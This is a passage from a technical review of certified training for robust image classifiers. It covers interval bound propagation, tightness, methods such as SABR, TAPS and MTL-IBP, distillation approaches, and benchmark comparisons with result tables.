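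The second property is stricter for networks whose outputs are more sensitive. If $M=1$, $c$ can be at most 0.28, and if $M=10$, it can be at most 0.046. The paper's main text gives only the simpler requirement $c=\tfrac12$, but the proof in the appendix supports that value only when $M\le\tfrac13$.

The theorem's conclusion follows largely from these assumptions. If the true box barely responds to a change in the weights and the IBP box responds strongly, then shrinking the IBP box must raise the ratio. The small example lacks the first property, because the ratio is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, but minimising its IBP radius still raised $\tau$. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss, whose gradient could lower $\tau$, and does not quantify the rise in $\tau$.

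The experiments are more convincing. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, using IBP, PGD and SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around an attack point. Under IBP and SABR, $\tau$ rose with the training radius until it reached 0.98. Under PGD it barely changed, so the increase comes from the interval bounds, not from robust training in general.

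Natural accuracy fell sharply as $\tau$ rose. At radii up to 0.005, a little over 1/255, the interval-trained networks lost more certified accuracy from this drop than they gained from being easier to verify. From 0.01 upwards, the gain was larger, and the verifier certified more images for them than for the adversarially trained networks. This resembles the crossover between IBP and tighter relaxations, but the comparison here is with adversarial training. The verifier had a limit of 200 seconds per image, so IBP's advantage at the larger radii may come partly from its networks being quicker to analyse.

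### Wide networks

If IBP-trained networks need paths with matching signs, more units should help by providing more possible paths. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that compresses $d$ inputs into $k$ numbers and then reconstructs them. When the data has only $k$ dimensions, the network can reconstruct each point perfectly, but it still enlarges boxes. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace and large $d$, the exact box grows by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt k$ and the IBP box by about $0.64k$, or 8 and 64 at $k=100$. With $k=d$, the network can copy its input, and neither box grows. IBP may therefore require layers as wide as the input, even when much narrower ones would be enough for the data.

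On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The certified share rose with depth up to seven layers, while $\tau$ fell. Beyond seven layers, the certified share dropped and $\tau$ rose again. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the deeper networks needed so much regularisation that they lost the benefit of their extra capacity. As they widened the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width, the certified share kept rising, with diminishing returns, and $\tau$ slowly fell.

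The gains carry over to test images but are mostly small. Widening networks to two or four times the usual width raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points in ten of eleven comparisons across IBP, SABR and IBP-R, which adds a lightly weighted IBP penalty to adversarial training. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which lost 0.2 points. The gain was much larger for a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers at $\epsilon=0.1$. Going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised its certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%, even though the network became less tight ($\tau$ fell from 0.87 to 0.80).

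### How much tightness a network needs

The next table compares methods for training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT, the staged method that runs attacks inside zonotopes, does not use interval bounds. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications and did not report certified accuracy for PGD.

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | $\tau$, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | $\tau$, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
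|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls every time $\tau$ rises. Certified accuracy doesn't follow a single pattern. At 2/255, COLT certifies nine points more than IBP, even though the IBP box on the COLT network is over a hundred times too wide. At 8/255, the two tightest networks certify the most. Tuning could explain some of the differences, since the results come from different papers, but the results show that high certified accuracy at the small radius doesn't require high tightness.

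Varying only SABR's box size avoids this problem. SABR's boxes have radius $\lambda\epsilon$, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary IBP. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, reducing $\lambda$ lowered $\tau$ and raised both natural and certified accuracy, until $\tau$ fell below 0.5 at $\lambda=0.4$. Full-size IBP therefore made the network much tighter than it needed to be. Mao and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ together and found that $\tau$ depended mainly on their product, so a network trained for 4/255 with half-size boxes should be about as tight as one trained for 2/255 with full-size boxes.

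The turning point at $\lambda=0.4$ probably isn't universal. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that tunes each training method separately, reports its best SABR result at this radius with $\lambda=0.1$ and a training radius of 3/255. The resulting boxes are less than half as wide as those at the turning point. Its version of SABR also shrinks the box after every ReLU, which weakens the regularisation further.

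The table uses the benchmark's seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 to show how far training can move away from tight intervals. TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, and STAPS does the same but starts from a small SABR box. MTL-IBP is the mixture of attack and IBP losses that the previous section compared with DeepPoly. Sampling 50 points per box gives a lower limit on the true share of unstable units, and interval bounds give an upper limit.

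| Trained with | Certified by IBP | Certified by complete verifier | Unstable units, at least | Unstable units, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 55.99% | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 57.11% | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 61.27% | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 63.61% | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 64.21% | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 64.41% | 1.53% | 3.42% |

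Across the six networks, the complete verifier certifies more images when IBP certifies fewer. IBP alone certifies nearly all the provably robust images on the IBP-trained network, but almost none on the MTL-IBP network, which has the highest certified accuracy.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev report the same relationship for $\tau$ itself. At small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), certified accuracy falls consistently as $\tau$ rises, and the best networks have a $\tau$ close to 0. At large radii (0.3 and 8/255), they find no clear relationship, and networks with similar $\tau$ can differ in certified accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the six methods' certified accuracies span more than eight points. On MNIST they span only about 0.3 points at either radius, and changing the random seed can move a score by a third of that or more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255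 they span less than three points, so a moderate relationship would be hard to see.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev weakened the interval part of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Natural and certified accuracy both rose at first, but past a certain point certified accuracy dropped sharply while natural accuracy kept rising. When they used plain PGD training, which has no interval part, their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each.

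### Unstable and inactive units

Complete verifiers work by splitting unstable units, so the number of these units measures how hard a network is to verify more directly than $\tau$ does. Both networks in the table have very few, but the MTL-IBP network has about one and a half times as many as the IBP network by the lower estimate, and it took twice as long to verify, about 75 hours in total. On MNIST, adversarial training leaves fewer unstable units than ordinary training, and certified training leaves fewer still. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the IBP network had a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method. At small radii, this reduction may be the part of interval training's effect that is worth keeping, because a network can have few unstable units, and so be practical to verify, without having tight interval bounds.

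Having many inactive units is not harmful in itself, although Shi and colleagues, and later Lyu and colleagues, suspected that IBP training hurts accuracy by switching off too many. Mao, Balauca and Vechev counted the units that were on for unperturbed test images. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off even more units than IBP did, yet had higher natural and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they kept more units on than IBP and again had higher natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more units on at the large radius. A network may still lack the capacity it needs if it can't keep enough units on when the task gets harder.

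### Regularisation and the loss surface

The loss-surface account complements the theory of tightness. To make IBP nearly exact, training has to move the weights from a $\tau$ near 0 to a $\tau$ near 1, and the continuity of the IBP loss may make this possible. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* credits IBP's popularity in training to its favourable optimisation properties, and notes that tighter relaxations are preferred for complete verifiers. A verifier works with fixed weights, so it can't make up for a loose bound by changing the network.

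Tightness may also partly explain the effect of the radius. Strong regularisation reduces accuracy at every radius, but at a small radius a network can be robust and verifiable without it. The tuned settings in *CTBENCH* are consistent with this, since MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. However, the search covered only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255, so it could not have shown whether a much smaller weight also works there.

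The account explains less about why tighter relaxations do worse. IBP's strong regularisation doesn't explain why hBox training fails to reach the weights that IBP training finds, and the jumps in hBox's loss remain the better explanation. Balauca and colleagues' suggestion that DeepPoly regularises too weakly at large radii is closer to the theory of tightness, and COLT's low $\tau$ and low certified accuracy at 8/255 are consistent with that suggestion. But COLT differs from DeepPoly in its loss as well as its relaxation, and neither study of $\tau$ includes networks trained on DeepPoly's own upper bound.

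## Training losses that are no longer upper bounds

At small perturbation radii, full interval training regularises a network more than necessary. The methods that outperformed plain IBP weaken the interval part of the loss and combine it with adversarial attacks. The resulting loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier must check the trained network to establish robustness.

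### A small box around an attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduces SABR, which still uses IBP to compute its loss but applies it to only a small part of the allowed box.

1. Run a PGD attack over the full box $B_\epsilon(x)$.
2. Choose a smaller radius $\tau=\lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and clip the attack's result so that every coordinate is within $\epsilon-\tau$ of $x$. This gives a centre $x'$ whose box $B_\tau(x')$ fits inside the allowed one.
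3. Propagate $B_\tau(x')$ with IBP and put the bounds on the logit differences into the cross-entropy formula.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, SABR clips it to 0.58 and propagates the interval from 0.56 to 0.60. The loss is an upper bound only for inputs in that small box, and an input elsewhere in the allowed box could have a higher loss. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary IBP, and $\lambda=0$ gives adversarial training.

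Shrinking the input box often shrinks the output box by a larger factor. For a ReLU whose input interval is centred at $-1$, a radius of 3 gives inputs from $-4$ to 2 and an output interval of width 2. Halving the radius to 1.5 cuts the output width to 0.5, and halving it again cuts the width to zero because every input is then negative. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input radius whenever the centres are more often negative than positive, as they are in trained networks.

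Weaker regularisation leaves more of the network's units active. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a SABR network with $\lambda=0.05$ keeps 36% of its units on for unperturbed images, about as many as an adversarially trained network, while an IBP network keeps 26%. The gradient of the SABR loss is also closer in direction to the gradient of the ordinary loss, with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for IBP. Lowering the SABR loss therefore conflicts less with classifying clean images correctly than lowering the IBP loss does.

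### Intervals first, an attack afterwards

TAPS, from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, splits the network instead of shrinking the box. IBP carries the full input box through the early layers and produces a box $[\underline z,\overline z]$ of possible hidden values. PGD then searches inside that hidden box, with a separate attack on each rival class:

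$$L_{\text{TAPS}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}\exp\Big(\max_{\hat z\in[\underline z,\overline z]} g_i(\hat z)-g_y(\hat z)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $g$ stands for the later layers, and the attacks approximate each maximum. The hidden box contains values that no allowed input can produce, which raises the loss, but the attacks may miss the worst point, which lowers it. Mao and colleagues intend the two errors to offset each other.

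COLT also attacks inside a hidden set, but it must train in stages because no gradient passes from the attack back to the early layers. TAPS supplies an artificial gradient, called a gradient connector. If the attack leaves a hidden value at the lower end of its interval, that end receives the whole gradient. Its share falls linearly to zero as the value moves to the midpoint, and the same rule applies to the upper end. For an interval from 0 to 1 and an attack that stops at 0.1, the lower end receives 80% of the gradient and the upper end none.

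TAPS minimises the product $L_{\text{TAPS}}\cdot L_{\text{IBP}}$ and by default weights the gradient of the TAPS factor five times as heavily as that of the IBP factor. SABR's boxes still grow in the late layers, and TAPS leaves the early layers fully regularised. STAPS combines the two methods by starting TAPS from SABR's small box, which spreads the reduction in regularisation more evenly across the layers.

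The position of the split controls how much interval regularisation remains. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, leaving five of the six ReLU layers to the attack raised certified accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6%, although the share that IBP alone could certify fell from 53.5% to 24.4%. At 8/255, the best split left one layer to the attack and gained only half a point. At this radius, Mao and colleagues found a sign of failed optimisation like the one seen with hBox. The network trained with one attacked layer scored best even when they evaluated it at the other splits, so better weights existed for those splits than training had found.

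### Mixing the two losses

Another way to reduce the influence of interval bounds is to keep adversarial training and add an interval term. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) do this with IBP-R, introduced in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. IBP-R runs the attack over a box larger than the target box and adds a penalty, computed from interval bounds, on the area that a relaxation encloses around the ReLUs. This area measures the gap between the exact verification problem and the verifier's approximation of it. It is zero for a stable unit, so the penalty encourages units to become stable without requiring tight interval bounds on the logits.

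In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), the interval bounds on the logits return, but with an adjustable weight $\alpha$. Let $d_i$ be the logit differences at the attack point and $\bar d_i$ their IBP bounds. The paper proposes three losses:

$$L_{\text{CC}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{(1-\alpha)d_i+\alpha\bar d_i}\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad L_{\text{Exp}}=L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

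CC-IBP averages the logit differences, MTL-IBP the losses, and Exp-IBP the logarithms of the losses. Unlike CROWN-IBP's average of two valid bounds, these mixtures are not guaranteed to be bounds, because one of the two values mixed comes from an attack. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the attack loss at $\alpha=0$ to the certified loss at $\alpha=1$. SABR also meets this definition, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$.

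In an invented example with two classes, an image has an attack loss of 0.4, a true worst-case loss of 0.5 and an IBP loss of 2.0.

| IBP weight $\alpha$ | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Weight that gives exactly 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.0625 | 0.139 |

With MTL-IBP, a weight of 0.05 gives $0.95\times0.4+0.05\times2.0=0.48$, which is below the true loss, and a weight of 0.10 gives 0.56, which is above it. Even 0.56 is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the attack and IBP losses could have been the same with a true loss of 0.6. Practitioners can't choose $\alpha$ to match the true loss exactly, because they don't know the true loss and have to use one $\alpha$ for every image. The table also shows why a given weight regularises most strongly under MTL-IBP, whose loss is never below the other two.

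For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues weighted the IBP loss by only 0.004. This can still have an effect because IBP losses are very large on networks with loose intervals. An IBP loss of 50, for example, would contribute 0.2. They also ran the attack at a radius of 4.2/255 while keeping the intervals at 2/255. The attack may then find an input outside the allowed box, so the attack loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss at the target radius.

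The next table gives the published CIFAR-10 results. The IBP row comes from the TAPS experiments because those networks were verified with the same complete verifier as the TAPS networks. IBP-R used a smaller network than the other methods.

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.3% | 56.1% | 48.2% | 34.6% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 27.9% |
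| SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| TAPS | 75.1% | 61.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% |
| STAPS | 79.8% | 63.0% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| CC-IBP | 80.1% | 63.8% | 53.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6% | 61.7% | 54.0% | 35.0% |

At 2/255, every method beats IBP by at least five points of certified accuracy and almost eight of natural accuracy. At 8/255, none gains even one point of certified accuracy, though most gain several points of natural accuracy. The order among the newer methods means little, because De Palma and colleagues tuned directly on the test images, which they say was usual in the field. When they retuned SABR on TinyImageNet, cutting $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.01 and strengthening the penalty on large weights, its certified accuracy rose from 20.5% to 25.9%, close to the 26.4% of CC-IBP. They conclude that the range over which a loss can be adjusted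 matters more than the formula that provides that range.

### Whether a closer approximation explains the gains

The SABR and TAPS papers attribute the methods' results to a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss. They argue that IBP overestimates this loss and so wastes capacity on robustness that the network already has, while a more accurate loss frees that capacity for classification.

Mao and colleagues tested the precision part on a three-layer MNIST network, small enough for a solver to find the exact worst-case margin of every test image. They compared that margin with each method's estimate. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. TAPS also had the highest certified accuracy on networks of this size, followed by SABR and then IBP.

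But TAPS doesn't train on this precise estimate alone, because its loss also includes the IBP factor. In a separate experiment on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, Mao and colleagues varied the weight of the TAPS factor's gradient and finally removed the IBP factor.

| Training loss | Natural | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Product, TAPS weight 5 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
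| Product, TAPS weight 15 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| Product, TAPS weight 20 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% |

The last three rows cover only the part of the test set that the verifier finished within two days, but the pattern is still clear. Training on the TAPS loss alone produced a network that resists attacks slightly better than the default one, yet the verifier proved robustness for fewer than one image in five. The imprecise interval factor pushed training toward weights that a verifier can handle, while the TAPS loss alone, however precise, did too little to favor them.

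De Palma and colleagues studied the same question on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. They held out a fifth of the training images and trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR with five values of $\alpha$ at each radius. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they used the bound that branch and bound obtained after 15 seconds on each logit difference, for 100 of the held-out images. For each method, they then picked the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest sum of ordinary and branch-and-bound loss, and the $\alpha$ that gave a training loss closest to the branch-and-bound loss. They retrained with these values on the full training set and obtained the following test accuracies.

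| Radius | Method | Lowest total loss: natural | Certified | Closest match: natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.0% | 63.7% | 81.9% | 61.1% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.3% | 63.3% | 79.9% | 62.4% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.7% | 63.3% | 81.5% | 60.0% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.6% | 35.1% | 51.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.2% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 33.8% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 57.2% | 33.5% | 52.0% | 35.0% |

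At 2/255, matching the branch-and-bound loss most closely lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The better networks were trained with losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss. That loss is never below the true loss, so they overestimated the true loss too. The comparison used only 100 images, and 15 seconds of branch-and-bound may leave the bound further from the true loss on one network than on another. Still, the results for all three methods agree with the TAPS experiment in suggesting that some overestimation helps when a verifier has to certify the trained network.

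At 8/255 the evidence is less clear than De Palma and colleagues suggest. They prefer the networks in the left-hand columns because the sum of natural and certified accuracy is higher. By certified accuracy alone, the closest match did at least as well for every method, and 1.5 points better for SABR. Precision therefore doesn't always hurt, but it doesn't predict the outcome well enough to explain why these methods work.

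### What the gains owe to tighter bounds

The methods behind the gains in the tables all use IBP rather than a tighter sound relaxation. SABR applies it to a smaller box, TAPS applies it to fewer layers, and the convex combinations give its result less weight. Müller and colleagues say that any relaxation could bound their small box and that they chose intervals because the resulting loss is easier to optimise. De Palma and colleagues give the same reason and add that intervals take little compute. These results therefore support the view that full interval losses overestimate too much at small radii, but they can't show what CROWN or DeepZ would contribute in place of IBP.

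CC-IBP relies heavily on the attack at the small radius. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the unperturbed one and raised the IBP weight to compensate, certified accuracy at 2/255 dropped from 63.8% to 38.8%. At 8/255 it dropped only from 35.3% to 33.2%, because training there relies mostly on the interval bounds.

Tight relaxations do matter after training. The next table shows how much of the CC-IBP networks' robustness each verifier could prove.

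| Setting | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0% | 52.4% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

As with the MTL-IBP network in the previous section, interval bounds alone certify almost no inputs at 2/255, but CROWN's fast bounds certify most of the inputs that the complete verifier can. At 8/255 the complete verifier makes little difference, which is one more reason the newer losses gain so little there.

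### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

If the intervals make a network verifiable, improving the part of training that uses attacks might raise accuracy while leaving the interval part unchanged. Two methods from 2026 try this with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of a teacher network. In both, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same seven-layer architecture as the student.

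*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* adds a distillation term to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The term compares the two networks' features, the hidden values just before the last affine layer. For each student feature $j$, the method moves from the value at the attack point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the lower and upper IBP bounds, which gives $\underline h_j$ and $\overline h_j$. With $t_j$ as the teacher's feature on the unperturbed image, the added term is

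$$\beta\sum_j\max\big\{(\underline h_j-t_j)^2,\;(\overline h_j-t_j)^2\big\}$$

The sum is an upper bound on the largest squared distance between student and teacher features in the box when $\alpha=1$, and the squared distance at the attack point when $\alpha=0$. The method uses the same $\alpha$ here as in the CC-IBP loss, so both parts of the loss mix attack and intervals in the same proportion.

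The experiment is better replicated than most in this field, with six training runs for each method and setting.

| Setting | CC-IBP natural | CC-Dist natural | CC-IBP certified | CC-Dist certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

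Every difference except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 exceeds the variation between runs. The students' verifiability could not have come from their teachers. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 had 88.2% natural accuracy, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for it, against 64.4% for its student. Adding similar terms to MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP-R also raised average certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points at 2/255, but only MTL-IBP's gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

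Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher away from the intervals. Their loss, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with a different attack term:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$$

$P_t(x)$ denotes the teacher's class probabilities on the unperturbed image, and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ denotes the student's on the attacked one. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Its gradient equals that of adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, but with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.05, that lead is $\ln(0.9/0.05)\approx2.9$.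 The attack term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT also falls outside the definition of an expressive loss.

AD-CERT certifies 65.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255, and 28.2% of TinyImageNet at 1/255. Melis and colleagues quote 64.6%, 35.5% and 27.9% for CC-Dist, whose natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher. When they reran both methods at 2/255 with the same teacher and hyperparameters, AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from the setup, because they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist averaged 64.4% over six runs in its original experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist or its teacher could narrow the gap.

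The interval part was as necessary here as in the earlier methods. Without it, the same distillation at 2/255 gave a student with 88.6% natural accuracy and 73.6% under attack, close to its teacher on both. Adding it lowered natural accuracy to 79.2% and accuracy under attack to 68.4%, but the verifier could then prove nearly all of the remaining robustness. The drop in natural accuracy was larger at 8/255, where the student was almost 20 points below its teacher.

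## Benchmarks with equal tuning, and accuracy under attack

Most scores in the earlier sections come from papers whose authors had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Two benchmarks instead use the same network, code and verification method throughout, and search systematically for good hyperparameters for every training method. Both cover only methods that use interval bounds, which Melis and colleagues say are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. CROWN-IBP is the only tighter relaxation among them, so it remains unknown how well DeepZ or CROWN would do with equal tuning.

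### One code base and one verifier

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained the standard seven-layer network with six certified methods, using one schedule for each dataset and radius. They searched over the strength of the L1 penalty, the weight of the natural loss and some of each method's own settings, and gave a complete verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected the batch normalisation in earlier code, some of which used different statistics for the natural loss and the attack, so that the two parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks. The table gives certified accuracies.

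| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21% | 93.90% | 57.11% | 32.59% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 98.40% | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% | 21.58% |
| STAPS | 98.47% | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37% | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% |

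The comparison of CROWN-IBP with IBP is the most relevant to the effect of tightness, because this version of CROWN-IBP uses the tighter bound throughout training. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP beats IBP by 1.1 points at 2/255 but loses by 2.7 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it wins by 2.3. Averages over three seeds confirm the differences at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, which are several times the standard deviations. At 2/255, the average lead is 1.4 points and the standard deviations are about 0.6, so that result could be partly due to chance. On MNIST, the averages differ by less than a tenth of a point.

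A stronger verifier could not reverse any of the three CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results, because in each one the losing method's accuracy under attack is lower than the winner's certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP loses at 8/255, with 32.77% accuracy under attack, and IBP loses at 2/255 (56.10%) and on TinyImageNet (19.84%). The benchmark may have hurt CROWN-IBP by using loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the whole loss at once instead of each logit difference. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP generally did better on CIFAR-10 without it.

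The newer methods still have a large lead at 2/255, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's. At 8/255 its lead in certified accuracy is 0.13 points, although its natural accuracy is almost six points higher. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method led IBP by half a point in the published results, but leads by 0.15 points with equal tuning.

Some rankings in the table still reflect the hyperparameter search more than the methods. SABR certifies less than CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, but Mao and colleagues mostly kept SABR's box sizes from the literature and otherwise tried only larger ones. Earlier retuning of SABR in the MTL-IBP paper had reached 25.9% with a much smaller box.

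The six methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255 each network certifies about a third of the 10,000 test images. All six fail on 5,206 images, compared with about 770 if their failures were independent. Those 5,206 images make up about four fifths of a typical network's failures, so changing the loss or the relaxation affects the outcome for relatively few images.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

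At 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network has higher natural accuracy than the one in *CTBENCH* (80.11% against 78.82%) but lower certified accuracy (63.24% against 64.41%). Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts to avoid judging a method by a single network's accuracies. A network is on a method's front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

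Their search for the front works as follows.

1. Train ten networks with random hyperparameters, drawn from ranges that include untried values as well as published ones. Measure natural accuracy, and use fast bounds to estimate certified accuracy.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each accuracy. This is a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
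3. Train the network expected to add most to the area beneath the front, among settings likely to meet a minimum on both accuracies. Update the models and repeat until there are 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search with three random seeds and merge the fronts.
5. Check the networks on the merged front with a complete verifier, skipping near-duplicates.

The next table gives the two ends of each front, with natural accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it, in per cent.

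| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: highest natural | Highest certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: highest natural | Highest certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: highest natural | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
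| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The older methods had been under-tuned, CROWN-IBP most of all. At 2/255, its best certified accuracy is almost four percentage points higher than in *CTBENCH*, and the same network's natural accuracy is almost nine points higher. Much of the improvement seems to come from giving the natural loss more weight. *CTBENCH* gave it at most 30% of the weight, whereas the best CROWN-IBP network ended training with about 63%. Kaulen and colleagues also found that shifting gradually from natural to certified loss was crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, but recent work had dropped this step.

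With better tuning, the tighter bound has a clear advantage at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's best-certified network beats both IBP networks in the table on both measures, and its certified accuracy is five points higher than IBP's best. The search allowed the tighter bound to be faded out during training, as in the original CROWN-IBP method, but in the three settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for this radius, the tighter bound's final share is 0.87, 1 and 1. At 8/255 the corresponding shares are 0.06, 0.01 and 0, so CROWN-IBP training ends as nearly or exactly IBP training. With the tighter bound faded out, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy is 34.78%, compared with 32.59% in *CTBENCH*, where the tighter bound stayed to the end. Other settings changed too, but an analysis of the search results also identified the final share as a key influence on certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

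CROWN-IBP's advantage on TinyImageNet mostly disappears. Its final shares there are between 0.63 and 0.75, but its certified accuracy is only 0.4 points higher than IBP's, and its natural accuracy is lower. A large part of its earlier lead must have come from IBP's settings. The search still favoured CROWN-IBP by giving each method the same number of trials rather than the same computing time. At 2/255, its search took 318 hours and IBP's took 96.

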